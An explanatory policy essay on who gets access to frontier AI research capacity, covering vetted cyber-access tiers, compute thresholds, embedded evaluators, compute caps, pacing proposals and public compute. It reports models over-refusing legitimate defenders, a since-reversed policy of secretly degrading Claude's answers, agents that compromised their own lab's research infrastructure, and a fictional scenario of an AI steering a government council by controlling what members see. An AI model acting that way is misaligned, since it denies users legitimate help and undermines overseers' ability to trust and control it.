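OpenAI vets users for wider access through a programme called Daybreak. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* introduced two tiers and argued that defenders needed strong tools before attackers used AI at scale. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for riskier work, such as writing an attack to test whether a system can withstand it. Approved users get fewer refusals from the models their tier covers.

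OpenAI reviews every application and lists four main factors: the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Individuals must be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check, and sign in with a physical security key. They can apply for Blue but not for Red, though OpenAI has made some exceptions.

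A user can contact support if the model refuses a legitimate request. OpenAI describes no appeal against a rejected application.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer restricted | The whole model | Advanced hacking functions |
| Who decided | Anthropic, after consulting others | OpenAI |
| First users with full access | 11 outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations | The US government and unnamed companies |
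| Main criteria | Damage that an attack on the applicant's software could do | Identity, risk, intended use, contribution to security |
| Appeal against rejection | None described | None described |
| Wider access | About 150 more organisations after eight weeks | Other functions promised to paying customers within days, hacking functions still restricted after almost three months |

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI planned to extend its advanced security functions to Daybreak Blue users after the first testers. On 21 November OpenAI was still working on this, and only Red customers had fewer refusals on Astra. By 30 November Blue users could get fewer refusals too, but only within an organisation that already had Red approval. An independent security researcher with Blue approval still had to use Astra with the standard safeguards or switch to a weaker model.

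Such restrictions hurt some of the people they are meant to help. Leading models had been refusing many cyber defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A refusal barely hinders an attacker who has another tool, but it may leave a small hospital's only security specialist without help.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to open the programme. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue. The company earns money by approving customers and may lose money by being cautious, while much of the harm from a bad approval falls on the public. It helps that a purchase does not guarantee access, but only OpenAI can check how it applies that rule.

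### Konwinski's objection

Restricted release gives private companies authority that nobody voted to give them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski warns of a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies use safety as a reason to decide who can do advanced research and which directions it can take. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and he does not argue for openness at all costs.

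Andy Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells data and AI software, and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service. Companies like these probably benefit when strong models are widely available and no single supplier can dictate terms, so his argument fits his business interests. That is a reason to check his evidence, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have commercial interests in the rules they defend.

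Konwinski's best evidence is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make Claude's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Researchers objected to the undisclosed changes, and Anthropic reversed the policy. He thinks Anthropic's mistake was to assume that the decision was its own. The secrecy also matters because a researcher who gets a refusal can complain or use another model, while one who gets a secretly weakened answer may publish a false result.

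Konwinski compares AI with the early internet, which grew quickly because anyone could build on its protocols without permission. The comparison works for the right to do research but not for its cost, because protocols are almost free to use, while chips are expensive. The internet's openness also let attackers connect as easily as anyone else, and equal access for attackers may be harder to tolerate in a world with stronger AI.

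He also argues that safety improves when many people can challenge assumptions and find mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. This is a good argument for letting independent researchers examine the strongest models. Developers wouldn't have to publish the weights, because a university team could study a hosted model under agreed security rules. He proposes a shared research institution with enough compute to work at the frontier, though he accepts that its budget would be smaller than those of the largest laboratories.

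### Positions in between

While the power argument is about who can direct a large and capable workforce of agents, the misuse argument is mostly about particular functions, such as breaking into networks. A developer can therefore sell general research ability widely and vet only the people who want the dangerous functions, as OpenAI did with Astra. Mathematicians, historians and economists lose almost nothing under this arrangement.

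This approach has two weaknesses. Safeguards have to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, which is hardest in fields such as security and biology, where the same knowledge can serve both purposes. The developer also still decides who gets access, even though it has an interest in the outcome. Requiring written reasons for each rejection and allowing appeals to an outside body would make the decisions fairer without opening the functions to everyone. Applicants would still have to reveal sensitive details of their work, and appeals may be too slow for defenders.

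Selling access widely does not stop a laboratory from keeping a stronger model for itself, so the number of laboratories also matters. Competing laboratories can watch one another and give customers alternatives. If one company's models had a secret loyalty, another company with equally good models would have the best chance of detecting it. But competition may also push all of them to release models too early. The leading American laboratories depend on many of the same suppliers and answer to the same government, which limits their independence. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would put some of the capacity to run AI under other governments.

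A single public project would end competition between laboratories, at least within one country, and would keep dangerous models under one set of rules. It would also give the best AI to a government that already controls the army, the police and taxation. 80,000 Hours warns that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. It describes a fictional scenario in which the US government merges all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. One company gets only three of the nine seats, but its AI systems advise the council and control what information members see, so the company gradually gets its way. Legislators and auditors would need equally strong AI from another source to oversee a public project, and if there were only one project, they would have no other source.

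On present evidence, the best arrangement is for several laboratories to sell most research functions to anyone who can pay, and to vet users of the few functions that could cause mass harm. This is safest while no laboratory has a long lead over the others. If the research gain per index point approaches 15%, even a small lead could become dangerous. The laboratories have most of the data needed to anticipate this.

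## How can governments observe and limit the use of research compute?

Governments can observe and withhold compute more easily than anything else that goes into AI research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large chip clusters are easy to detect because they fill huge buildings and draw a lot of power. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. Chips are easy to count, and their specifications show how much work they can do. Very few companies make them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

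Ideas are much harder to control. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Regulating chips is most useful for governing large training runs. Running a copy of a finished model takes relatively few chips, and Sastry and colleagues accept that governments will often be unable to tell where one is running. Governments can still find out who has the most capacity to run models. But a frontier laboratory's agents may run in the same data centres that serve its paying customers, and from outside the building, a chip running a research agent looks much like one running a chatbot.

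### Thresholds that count only training

Most existing rules use a training-compute threshold, a number of training operations above which a model's developer has legal duties. The European Union's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations a week, so a thousand of them would reach the threshold in about a year. A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did a 2023 US executive order that the government has since rescinded.

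A model's training compute stays the same whether it answers one question or runs 10,000 agents. Even a rule that counted inference in the same units would miss very large research jobs. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model had a trillion active parameters, which is only a guess, writing the 130 billion tokens would have taken about 2.6 × 10²³ operations. That is about a fortieth of the EU threshold, though the estimate leaves out everything the agents read.

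Ord argues that inference scaling also makes the threshold a worse guide to what a model can do. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference. This is close to his rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training compute, which gives a gain of 2.8 orders of magnitude. The gains eventually level off, but developers keep finding ways to postpone that point.

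Internal use is a bigger gap. Ord points out that the EU threshold requires oversight only once the developer places the model on the EU market. Until then, the developer can use the model in its own research and use the results to train a better one, as many times as it likes. The public and the regulator may not know how capable the developer's best model is.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They accept that training compute is a crude measure of risk, because it imperfectly predicts how well a model predicts text, which imperfectly predicts its capabilities, which imperfectly predict its risks. But a regulator can calculate it easily before the model exists, and a threshold spares small developers. Closer examination should then be used to decide which safeguards the developer needs. The AI Act roughly follows this approach. A developer can try to show that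 a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

Ord largely agrees that thresholds are worth keeping, since the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most training compute. However, Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, is now outdated. They recommended this because later stages usually added only about 1% more compute. Ord cites a report that, for Grok 4, xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from trial and reward, as on pre-training. The AI Act's recitals say that developers should count both.

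Regulators can test models with large inference budgets, and developers following the EU's code of practice already have to take inference into account. Ord also suggests a second, lower threshold of about 10²⁴ for models trained to reason at length, or triggers based on capabilities, which the AI Act would allow but SB 53 would not. These changes would identify more of the models that matter, but governments would need other instruments to find out how much research a laboratory does with them.

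| Instrument | What it records | Who sees the result | Required by the AI Act or SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Who rents chips, who owns the customer, how much it rents | The cloud company, and the government on request | No |
| Reports on internal use | Risks from internal models, and possibly agent use and research progress | A regulator, sometimes the public | SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments |
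| Evaluators inside laboratories | Safety practices, incidents and training methods | The evaluators and those they may report to | No |
| Limits on research compute | The share of chips used to improve AI | An auditor, and the regulator or the public | No |

New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Identity checks at cloud companies

Heim and Koessler support requiring the largest cloud companies to verify who their customers are, as banks must. A compute threshold would determine which companies have to comply, and only a handful would meet it. The American export rule of November 2026 already prompts such checks abroad, but only to find companies from embargoed countries.

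Such checks work best against a secret training run, which benefits from having many chips in one place, while agents can easily work from several places. If a limit applied at 760 H100s, for instance, a customer could stay under it by renting 700 from each of three providers, perhaps through three different companies. Ord expects identity checks and data-centre monitoring to become less effective as more firms become able to supply inference.

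A customer can also buy tokens from an AI developer instead of renting chips. The cloud provider then sees only the developer, so the developer would have to check its own customers. Checking a frontier laboratory's identity also adds no information, since its cloud provider already knows who it is.

### Reports on internal research

The laboratories are the heaviest users of research agents, so governments have to get much of their information from them. California already gets some under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and covers companies with a model above the threshold and over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries are about risk, so companies don't have to report how many agents they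 run or how much compute the agents use.

OpenAI argues that the law should go further and require frontier developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Its September report shows what such a disclosure might include: agent use in dollars and workdays, the number of experiments, success rates for tasks of different lengths, and how often people had to step in.

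A company could meet such a requirement without revealing much unless the law defined each measure. OpenAI acknowledges that the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code its researchers produce, are hard to interpret. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, for example, but the company also had far more compute than a year earlier. A company could also easily change what it counts as an experiment or a researcher. It has reasons to make progress look faster, to impress investors, or slower, to avoid worrying regulators.

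### Evaluators inside the company

Someone with access to the laboratory's records can check such figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

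With deep access to Anthropic, METR found an acceleration in capabilities that is much harder to see in released models alone. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to research. The acceleration is considerably larger than OpenAI's internal index suggests, and it makes the estimates based on public data look somewhat dated.

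But outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, along with other findings that influenced METR's view of the risk. A regulator would need the right to read the full version.

Evaluators can also miss work that a company does on a system they do not know about, and a company that admits them voluntarily can later stop. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, questions the independence of the likely auditors, alleging that they have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It does not show that Anthropic controls their conclusions. A government could still remove much of the suspicion by choosing and paying the evaluators itself.

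### Where OpenAI's chips went

OpenAI's experience suggests that restricting one model does little to reduce total AI research. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August 2026, the number of GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

Together, these percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs in question before the restriction and about a tenth afterwards. The total fell by only about 2%.

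By contrast, an earlier restriction sharply reduced training compute while teams adapted their work. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Researchers could avoid the Astra rule by choosing another model, but they all needed this service and could not easily work around its loss.

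The August figures are still weak evidence about regulation in general. They cover one week, one company and one kind of training. Much of the Astra work before 7 August tested the new security measures, so that period was not a normal baseline. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that OpenAI wanted its restriction to work. A company that resented a rule might look harder for ways around it.

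GPU counts also cannot show whether the substitute work was equally useful. If experiments on weaker models taught researchers less about how to build the next frontier model, the restriction slowed progress more than we would expect from the 2% figure. It may also have achieved its main purpose of containing a dangerous model. A government can restrict a particular model to prevent it from breaking into computers, but to slow AI research it has to look at the company's total compute.

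### A cap on compute for AI research

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), by three writers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, calls for making the use of all of a company's chips visible. It argues that almost every plan to slow AI research depends on this information, because a company could otherwise obey the rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on the rest.

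Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the accounting could work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit and classifies each job according to whether it helps to make AI more capable. AI systems do some of the sorting and people do the rest.
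3. It publishes the share of compute in each category, and an independent auditor checks the result.

A regulator could then cap the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. In Larsen and Dean's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Since the cap would apply only to research on AI itself, mathematicians and biologists outside the company might find it easier to get compute.

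Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway AI progress driven by AI research, by one year. A simple calculation gives a similar delay. Cutting research from 66% to 15% of a company's compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4. Anthropic's total spending on compute grew 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If a company's compute kept growing at that rate, research compute would return to its level before the cap after about 13 months. A fixed share therefore delays the growth of research but doesn't stop it, and Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

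The hardest part is deciding which work counts toward the limit. Larsen and Dean would include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes it safer, but they admit that they have no precise definition. A company could get around the limit by labelling an experiment as safety research, by having a model that it nominally runs for customers do research for its own staff, or by using a rival's model. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

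Some plans would delay large training runs without restricting other research. Lifland warns that better methods would then accumulate unused, and that progress could jump when regulators approved a run. OpenAI's August data suggest the same problem, since researchers moved quickly to whatever work was still allowed.

### Proposals to slow down

The compute cap is one of several proposals for "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. The idea gained support in late July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools.

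One signatory was Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In September he said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki also wanted the companies' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

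On 22 November Pachocki proposed a more specific limit. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, developers would agree not to cross common thresholds until they could understand and monitor AI better. One measure would be perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss used in the "meek models" argument.

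Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but he has not said where the limit should be. Laboratories use different data, so they would first have to agree on a common test. Later training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after pre-training, and neither perplexity nor training compute changes when a company runs more agents.

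Amodei's plan relies more on regulators. In September he called for embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and attempts to coordinate with authoritarian governments. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarises:

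- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or authorised auditors would test models and could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or using models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

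A waiting period before each new model joins the research effort would give people time to study it. To enforce the wait, evaluators would need to know which model runs on every internal chip. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so the rule would slow self-improvement without reducing compute.

### Rivals, incumbents and critics who want more

Many people object that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will overtake them. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they learn from the outputs of American models and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. How much they would slow down depends on how much of their progress comes from imitation. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.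 A one-year delay could erase that lead if Chinese developers kept their present pace. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls while the two governments try to coordinate.

Any company that slows down alone risks falling behind domestic rivals. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, so a voluntary delay at Anthropic could give Google a few weeks' advantage.

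Another objection is that the largest companies would write the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that only frontier laboratories can afford the lawyers, and that Amodei neglects the danger that officials could misuse their power to stop a model. Heim and Koessler answer that compute thresholds exempt small developers, but this helps less once a start-up grows large enough to compete.

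A percentage cap could be especially hard on newcomers. An established laboratory can comply by moving chips from research to serving customers, while a start-up without customers cannot. A company with ten times the compute would also be allowed ten times as much research compute. Dean and Larsen consider applying the rule only to companies at the frontier, which would remove most of this problem. An absolute limit on research compute per company would treat large and small laboratories more equally, but might encourage large ones to split up.

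Other critics think the plans are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a general pause because he believes developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

### What companies have adopted so far

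By early December 2026, companies had voluntarily adopted parts of these proposals, but Congress had not made any of them law. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has announced that it will allow them in some form, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September, encourages similar steps but is also voluntary. There is no agreement yet on the common limits Pachocki proposed.

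Anthropic has also introduced a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff may not use it for research on future models, except for safety work. La Nación reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, and postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January.

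Democrats won control of Congress in November and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee on AI, but federal rules face opposition from President Trump, who is against broad restrictions on AI development. The states may therefore continue to matter. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants his five principles to be a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state laws.

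Compute accounting matters even for voluntary measures such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training. During those weeks, the company could use the chips meant for pre-training to serve customers, run safety tests or try out better training methods. If it tried out better methods, it might start in January with a stronger design and make up some of the lost time. A verified account of its compute would let outsiders see how it had used the chips.

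## What would widen access, and what would it cost?

Limits on the largest laboratories would not by themselves give a university any chips. Several governments already provide public compute, which is computing capacity they pay for and allot to researchers or firms. But most of it is time on chips, and anyone who wants to use the strongest agents also needs tokens from a commercial developer.

### Public compute that already exists

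The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported more than 800 research projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads NAIRR, announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into lasting infrastructure, though NAIRR still lacked permanent legal status. The NAIRR task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years (Axios, 2024). Anthropic spends that much on training, research and internal use in about 80 days at its early 2026 rate.

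*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) describes how the pilot allocates its resources. Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States but need not be citizens. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a call from one of the participating national laboratories, also admits start-ups and small businesses that have federal grants. A full application is three pages long. At least two reviewers judge the project's feasibility, its need for the resources, the team's experience and its fit with the programme's focus areas. A committee with a member from every supplier then matches successful projects to machines. Applicants hear within three months, and a project can last a year.

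In 2025, the federally funded machines open to NAIRR projects had about 1,360 Nvidia H100-generation chips, though other programmes also allocated some of them. NSF has put $20 million into Nexus, a supercomputer at Georgia Tech. According to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy*, at least 90% of its capacity will go to researchers across the country through peer review.

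NAIRR covers some use of commercial models, but it relies on company contributions. NSF's list of pilot commitments includes up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change. At $600 a day, the median for OpenAI's own researchers in August 2026, $1 million would last one researcher less than seven years. UCR Research Computing's *KB008* (2026), a guide for staff at a Californian university, still listed credits from both companies in February 2026.

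One application that Michael and Middelkoop present as excellent is for $16,000 of OpenAI tokens to run a public data service for a year. It shows the expected monthly tokens multiplied by their price, so reviewers can check the sum. An agent's bill is much harder to predict. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left most of their API budgets unspent, and Astra's successful attempts at Erdős problems cost from $47 to $1,384. NAIRR's small start-up awards help because applicants get an answer within two weeks and can measure what a trial costs before they ask for more.

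Governments can also run models themselves. The Texas Advanced Computing Center has a public inference service called Sagebrush, which it is expanding with a $5 million NSF award, according to its chip supplier, SambaNova (2026). The centre wants the service to support agents in particular scientific fields. Researchers who use it avoid a commercial developer's prices, but can use only the models it hosts.

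Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers: Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel chips. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers at 43 British universities have used them for 414 projects. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get time. The last column shows each award divided by the 2,400 GPU-hours of the Dublin job.

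| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Jobs like the one in Dublin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers from universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 over 3 months | 4 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized UK firms | Up to 20,000 over 3 months | 8 |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority areas such as fusion and medical research | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | 21 to 580 |

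The Gateway route provides no funding, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, an announcement from UKRI, the national research funder. Successful applicants can run an open-weight agent on the supercomputers but need a separate grant to buy tokens for commercial models. In July 2026 the government added a call for cloud access to its programme page, *AI Research Resource* (2026), so its support may extend beyond its own machines.

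AIRR's capacity met demand at first but has begun to fall short, partly because the programme now also serves start-ups backed by a government venture fund. The government has committed £1 billion to expand AIRR at least 20-fold by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). Salmon reports a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that annual demand for AI compute will grow about 30-fold by 2031, from 33–40 billion H100-hours to 1.1 trillion.

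Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of British demand, which is hard to reconcile with those totals if they cover only Britain. Isambard-AI's chips could supply at most 48 million hours a year, or about 0.15% of 33 billion. The survey behind the report probably over-represents people who already use national machines, which might explain some of the discrepancy.

By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with technical help. Start-ups and small firms can apply for free GPU time, from a few thousand hours to more than 50,000, and researchers apply through separate calls. The IndiaAI Mission pays up to 40% of what approved users spend on GPUs in private data centres. In late 2025 it offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of less than $1 an hour each. Both programmes subsidise chips, so users generally need other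 money to run agents on commercial models. California's law SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public cluster, CalCompute, and report by January 2027, but it provided no chips.

### What $100 million would buy

In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional AI hubs. According to NSF's press release, the money will pay for coordination, staff and training, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists pool the compute. A government could instead spend the whole $100 million on research compute.

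| Use | Price of one | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A year of agent use at OpenAI's median rate in August | $150,000 | 670 |
| A year of agent use at OpenAI's median rate in October | $600,000 | 170 |
| A job the size of the Navier–Stokes run, at API prices | $6.5 million | 15 |
| A search as large as OpenAI's whole campaign | $15 million | 6 |
| Chips for a job like the one in Dublin, at $3 per GPU-hour | $7,200 | 14,000 |

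One job the size of the Navier–Stokes run costs as much as 43 researcher-years at the August rate. Whether it does more good than spreading the same money over many problems depends on how quickly returns diminish. If progress on a problem grows with the square root of the effort, 43 researcher-years would advance one problem only 6.6 times as far as one researcher-year would. Spending one researcher-year on each of 43 problems would produce 43 times as much progress in total as one researcher-year, so the single job is better only if its problem is at least 6.6 times as important as the average alternative.

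Navier–Stokes may well have met that standard, but a committee choosing 15 famous problems in advance would probably have included several that no agent could solve. The square-root rule also fails for problems where a small effort achieves nothing, and Navier–Stokes may be one of them.

Public money also does more good where nobody else would spend it. AI companies already compete to solve famous problems for the publicity, but they have much less reason to study a rare crop disease or check a rival's safety claims. A public programme should therefore spend most of its budget on many moderate-sized grants and keep some for a few projects that turn out to need much more.

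A committee can choose those projects in stages. With $100 million, it could give 2,000 projects $10,000 each, then give the best 200 another $150,000 each. The remaining $50 million would cover seven jobs the size of the Navier–Stokes run and $4.5 million for experts to check results. UKRI uses a version of this for some AIRR awards, releasing the full allocation of GPU-hours only after the applicant has shown that the work is feasible and can scale.

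Staged awards favour fields where early results are easy to check, such as mathematics, so a committee may need separate budgets for fields like history. Reviewers also disagree about which proposals are best, as the NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed. Drawing lots among the proposals near the cut-off would take less work than debating them and perhaps be no less accurate. For the same scheme, UKRI is trying distributed peer review, in which applicants assess one another's proposals. This spreads the work, but applicants have to judge their competitors.

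### Who would pay for wider access

Most proposals go beyond grants to researchers. They differ in who bears the cost.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute | Taxpayers, or companies that must hand over capacity | People who can use their share or sell it |
| Universal basic agency | Taxpayers | People without a capable agent |
| Token tax that funds access | AI companies and, through higher prices, their customers | Whoever receives the revenue as compute |
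| Quota on large holders | Large laboratories and cloud companies | Researchers who get the reserved capacity |
| Equal-treatment duties | Companies that now favour their own products or partners | Start-ups and universities that can already pay |
| Academic discounts | Suppliers, sometimes with government help | Universities |

### A share for everyone

Universal basic compute would give each person a share of computing power, as a basic income gives them money. Sam Altman raised the idea in a 2024 interview, suggesting that people could use their share, sell it or donate it. In a country of 10 million people, a share worth $20 a month would cost $2.4 billion a year. Each person would get $240 a year, less than half the cost of one failed attempt at an open Erdős problem.

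If 10,000 people pooled their shares, they would have $2.4 million a year for a project they cared about. Many would probably sell their shares instead. The most likely buyers are the companies that already use the most compute, so the scheme would redistribute money while those companies kept using most of the chips. When chips are scarce, giving everyone vouchers would also raise prices, and much of the subsidy would go to chip owners.

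*Agentic Inequality* discusses "universal basic agency", an entitlement to a capable agent. Under this idea, access to agents is a primary good, the philosopher John Rawls's term for things such as income and basic rights that people need whatever else they want from life. As Sharp and colleagues describe it, everyone should have an agent good enough to be useful in practice, even if some people have better ones or more of them. A government could provide the agents directly or subsidise private services.

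Such an agent might help someone appeal a tax decision or apply for a grant. It would do much less for a mathematician who needs a thousand parallel attempts, because the entitlement covers quality more than quantity. Sharp and colleagues note that governments have a mixed record of providing digital services, and that guaranteeing access through a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. People with few alternatives would suffer most if the public agent broke down or its supplier stopped improving it.

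### Taxing tokens

A token tax could pay for public compute, but Irwin and colleagues want the tax to replace revenue that governments would lose if AI displaced workers. Research would then have to compete with pensions and hospitals for the money unless the law reserved some of it for compute.

The tax would be hard to enforce because the AI company itself counts the tokens. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud provider check the count against its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for the type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect how the company generates its output. The first two methods do not work reliably yet, so for now every audit would need access to the company's systems.

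The tax would also miss the heaviest users, because it applies at the point of sale and a laboratory doesn't sell tokens to its own researchers. Outsiders would pay more for their agents and OpenAI's staff wouldn't, so the gap in access would widen unless the government spent the revenue on access for outsiders. Companies that run open-weight models on their own chips could also avoid the tax.

Irwin and colleagues consider a tax on computation, which would be easier to audit and could cover internal use. They prefer taxing tokens because a tax on computation shrinks as models become more efficient. If a developer halves the computation needed to write 1,000 tokens, it halves its tax bill even though the output is worth just as much.

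### Quotas and equal treatment

A quota would require large holders of compute to reserve part of it for public research. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, so a 1% quota would have released about $90 million worth in those six months. A company could comply by giving researchers its oldest chips or hours when demand is low, so the law would have to specify quality as well as quantity. Sharp and colleagues warn that forced redistribution could take resources from large projects that benefit society. That loss would be small under a 1% quota but might be substantial under a 30% quota.

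Capping a large company's compute would do little for universities unless the freed chips were reserved for them. Otherwise the chips would go to the next-highest bidder, probably another AI company.

Equal-treatment duties would instead control the terms on which companies sell. A cloud company might have to offer a start-up the same price and waiting time as it offers similar customers, including its own AI division. This matters because some laboratories rent compute from their competitors. A laboratory might likewise have to sell its models to rivals and critics on the same terms as to everyone else. Sharp and colleagues also mention interoperability standards, which would make it easier to move an agent from one company's systems to another's.

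These duties need little public money, but an equal price does not help a group that cannot afford it. Cloud companies could also keep giving volume discounts that only the largest customers can get. A laboratory also needs to be able to refuse a customer on safety grounds, for example one who wants to break into networks. It could misuse that exception to refuse a competitor, so an outside body would have to review refusals.

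Competition authorities can already act against a dominant company that shuts out rivals. They would first have to prove dominance, which is difficult when several laboratories sell similar models. The case could take years, and by then the model in dispute would be obsolete. A duty written into law in advance would work faster, but it might fit the market badly if the technology changed.

### Discounts and dependence on a supplier

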